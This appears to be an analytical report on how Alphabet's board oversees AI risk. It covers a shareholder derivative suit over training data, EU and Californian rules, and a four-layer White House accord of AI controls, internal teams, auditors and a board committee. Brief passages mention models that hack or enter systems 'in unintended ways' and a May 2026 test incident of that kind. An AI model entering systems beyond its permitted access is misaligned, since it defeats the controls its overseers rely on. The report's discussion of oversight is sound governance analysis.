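On 11 November 2026 a shareholder named Phil Rosen brought a derivative suit in federal court in Northern California. Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026) lists 13 directors and officers as defendants, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Rosen accuses them of adopting "an unlawful business strategy" for building AI. His allegations, none of which a court has accepted, include the following:

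- Google trained models on "multiple pirated datasets". Rosen names Z-Library, a source of pirated books, and two collections of image data called LAION-400M and LAION-5B.
- It took recordings, compositions and lyrics from YouTube and other sources to train its music models.
- It extracted voiceprints, the measurable features that identify a speaker, from "hundreds of thousands of hours" of speech. It used them in products such as Gemini Live and NotebookLM.
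- Investors didn't know about these legal risks while Alphabet spent $169.6 billion buying back its own shares, a claim that Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, described.

Rosen's claim that the board ignored warnings concerns its duty of oversight. He alleges that the company's conduct brought on a "tidal wave of litigation" over copyright and biometric data (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*).

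Google had faced such lawsuits before. Copyright holders filed a joint complaint, *In Re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2024), almost two years before Rosen sued. In May 2026 seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued under an Illinois law that requires written consent before a company collects someone's voiceprint. The plaintiffs believe their voiceprints are now part of the models and can't be deleted on request, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. The full Board oversees significant litigation, so the directors have very likely heard about at least some of these lawsuits.

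But directors who know about a lawsuit don't necessarily know that the company broke the law. The law on training data was also unsettled. In June 2025, for example, a federal judge ruled that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Alphabet's directors could reasonably have believed that training on copyrighted material was legal, though that defence would be weaker if they knew the material came from pirate sites.

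Rosen's phrase "unlawful business strategy" implies that the directors knowingly chose to break the law, which is worse than weak oversight. Directors who do that act in bad faith, however profitable the choice might be. To prove it, Rosen would need evidence of what the directors knew and approved, such as minutes, briefing papers or emails. News coverage of the complaint doesn't appear to quote any.

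The complaint also resembles others. The *Apple Derivative Complaint* (2026), which a shareholder brought against Apple's directors a few months earlier, likewise alleges that the company took voiceprints from "hundreds of thousands of hours of human speech recordings". The voiceprint suit of May 2026 makes the same allegation in nearly the same words. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability, described similar suits against the boards of Microsoft and Adobe, and ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* treated them as part of a trend. The overlap suggests that Rosen built at least some of his claims from public material that would fit several AI developers. Those claims may still be true, but a judge will want to know what Alphabet's own directors saw.

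The plaintiffs in the voiceprint suit argue in the *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) that the parent company is responsible because Alphabet's annual report describes the relevant AI research as an "Alphabet-level activity". That phrase is mainly an accounting category for costs that Alphabet doesn't charge to one of its businesses, so it doesn't by itself show that the board supervised the research.

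Rosen's case was less than a month old in early December, so a ruling by then on its merits was very unlikely. The first important dispute will probably be over whether he should have asked the board to sue.

In a second suit, from September, the Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System makes a more conventional claim about ignored warnings, accusing Alphabet's directors of disregarding a long series of privacy violations (Bot Mutiny, *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches*, 2026). The pension fund cites record penalties over children's data on YouTube and more than $2 billion in costs from actions by state attorneys general. Penalties and settlements are stronger warnings than pending lawsuits, because they have already cost the company money. The suit isn't mainly about AI, but its outcome could show how much a court expects Alphabet's directors to do after repeated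 warnings.

A lawsuit can change how the board works even if the plaintiff never wins a judgment. The 2025 settlement created the Risk and Compliance Committee without a finding of wrongdoing by the directors, and the court kept the power to enforce the settlement, according to Bloomberg Government. A lawyer quoted in Brassil's *Alphabet's $500 Million Settlement Shows Need for Risk Oversight* expected more such suits because plaintiffs' lawyers were "looking very hard" at how boards monitor and respond to risk.

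### European and Californian rules

Google signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security deals with systemic risk, which means large-scale harm from the most capable models, and one passage covers who inside the company should be responsible for it. Signatories agree to divide four jobs among suitable people:

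| Job | Who might do it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Managing the risk from particular models | Executives and the managers under them |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive who isn't also in charge of research or products, such as a chief risk officer |
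| Checking that the whole process works | Internal auditors, with outside assessors where appropriate |

Companies can arrange these jobs to suit their own structure. But a signatory that assigns oversight to a specific board committee or independent body, and fills the other three jobs in a similar way, can presume it has met this part of the code. Alphabet would therefore have a regulatory reason to name a committee, whatever its shareholders want. If it relied on the AGI Futures Council instead, it would have to explain how a group that includes senior managers is independent.

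Google's Frontier Safety Framework names no board committee. Its phrase about responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" nearly matches the code's wording, so Google probably wrote the governance section with the code in mind. However, the section does not specify what each level is responsible for. Google may have told European regulators more, because signatories give the EU's AI Office their full frameworks and can publish shorter versions.

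Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the rules for these models from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A company that departs from the code doesn't automatically break the Act, but it has to show that it complies in some other way.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying out its safety procedures. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company can satisfy these provisions without mentioning directors, and Google's published framework does not mention them.

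SB 53 requires large developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report a danger to the public or a breach of the statute. The company must share those reports, and its responses to them, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an engineer used this channel to warn that a Gemini model was unsafe, executives could not lawfully withhold the warning from the directors.

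That is a much firmer rule than anything in Alphabet's charters, but it applies to the directors of the company that develops the model. Google might argue that the developer is Google LLC, so the reports can go to that company's leaders and not to Alphabet's board. That argument would be awkward because Alphabet tells shareholders that its full Board oversees AI risk. The rule also depends on an employee speaking up, so it doesn't require managers to send directors a bad test result that nobody has complained about.

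### The four layers of the White House accord

Pichai signed the accord on 29 September 2026 alongside leaders of Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is one page long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced its main terms. They set out four layers:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
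2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** It makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** "An independent committee of the board of directors" oversees the people running the controls and both sets of auditors, receives their reports, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

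The design is close to the one Jonas Schuett and other researchers have proposed, though it includes no power to delay a release. It would help directors most by letting them hear from people other than the executives in charge of Gemini. Because the controls cover training, directors might also hear about a dangerous ability months before Google planned to release the model. An incident like the May 2026 test should reach the committee under the fourth layer, since the accord specifically mentions models entering systems they shouldn't.

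The accord's requirement that the committee "ensure" problems are fixed is stronger than anything in the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter, which doesn't let the committee order Google DeepMind to repair a safeguard. To meet that requirement literally, the committee would need either new powers or a promise that the full Board would support it if managers refused to fix a problem.

On 3 December White House officials met the companies to discuss dates. CNA (2026) reported the following timetable:

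| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The committee's meeting is only an aim, while the White House described the other three items as agreements or commitments. An auditor hired at the end of December would have only about a month before the committee met, and the standards for judging the controls might be only days old. At the first meeting, the directors will probably see plans and a list of completed steps, not findings about Gemini.

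The subject of that meeting is also narrower than the accord's wording. A committee could confirm that Google had formed a team, hired an auditor and adopted standards, and conclude that the company had complied, without knowing whether the controls would catch a dangerous model. The directors could learn that only after the auditor had done some work.

### Choosing the committee

Alphabet doesn't appear to have announced which committee will do the work or whether a charter will change. The full Board can't do it, because the accord specifies an independent committee. The Risk and Compliance Committee is the natural choice, since it already has the access and budget. The Audit Committee has more experience with auditors, but the two committees have the same members. Alphabet could also create a new committee that includes John Hennessy or Frances Arnold for their scientific training.

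Whichever it chooses, the arrangement will differ from the one the board defended in April, when it said the charters didn't need to change. Less than four months after shareholders rejected Proposal 12, Pichai signed a document under which a committee should oversee AI controls and receive reports on them.

The board could say that its position hasn't changed. In April it objected to changing a charter, and the accord doesn't require a charter change. The board can assign the work to a committee by resolution and keep overall responsibility for AI with the full board. Proposal 12 was also broader in some respects, because it covered human rights and other effects on users, while the accord concentrates on dangerous capabilities and models that misbehave.

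The practical argument for leaving AI out of the charters is now much weaker, because Google has agreed that one committee should regularly hear about an important part of AI risk. If the directors intend to do this, a sentence in a charter would add little burden and would let shareholders see if they stopped.

It's also unclear whether the directors agreed to the accord before Pichai signed it. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk to sign White House Super Intelligence* reported that he confirmed Google's commitment in a post the same day and emphasized that the company tests models before release. A chief executive can hire an auditor, but he can't create a board committee or tell independent directors what to review, so Google's promise on the fourth layer depends on a decision by the full Board.

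### No penalties, and the comparison with financial audits

A legal analysis on Mondaq noted that the accord has no penalties for companies that break their promises and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It sets no qualifications for auditors, no rules on their independence and no requirement to publish their findings. Companies will choose and pay their own evaluators. Kumari pointed out in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't specify a common testing method. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "all self-regulating", according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026).

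Supporters reply that the design has already worked elsewhere. Pichai compared the new processes with large corporations' financial controls, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". The Mondaq analysis also saw merit in the idea, because technical rules for AI could soon be out of date, while a requirement for independently tested controls should last longer.

The comparison is fair for the layers themselves, but financial audits also have the force of law behind them:

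| | Financial audit of a US listed company | AI audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Detailed accounting rules | Companies are to develop standards together |
| Who chooses the auditor | The board's audit committee, by law | The company; the accord doesn't specify who decides |
| Auditor's independence | Federal rules limit other work for the same client | No definition |
| What the public sees | A signed opinion with the annual accounts | Nothing required |
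| Penalty for breaking the rules | Fines, lawsuits and sometimes prison | None in the accord |

Much of that legal backing exists because the layers failed without it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it had an audit committee and a leading accounting firm as its auditor. But the firm also earned large consulting fees from Enron, so it had good reason to keep Enron's managers happy. The following year, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted such consulting and gave audit committees control over the outside auditor. Alphabet could copy these protections voluntarily by having its committee choose the AI auditor, approve the fee, and meet the auditor without managers present.

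The signatories left open the possibility that governments might later turn these steps into law. Until then, the duty of oversight may give the accord some indirect force. Suppose that in the spring of 2027 the outside auditor tells the committee that Google's cyber tests are inadequate, and Google releases a new model without improving them. The White House couldn't fine anyone under the accord. But if the model caused a disaster, shareholders could ask for the committee's records, which would include a dated warning that three named directors had received. The directors could defend themselves by showing that they had questioned the managers and pressed for better tests. If they had read the warning and done nothing, they would have much more trouble claiming good faith than directors who had never received one.
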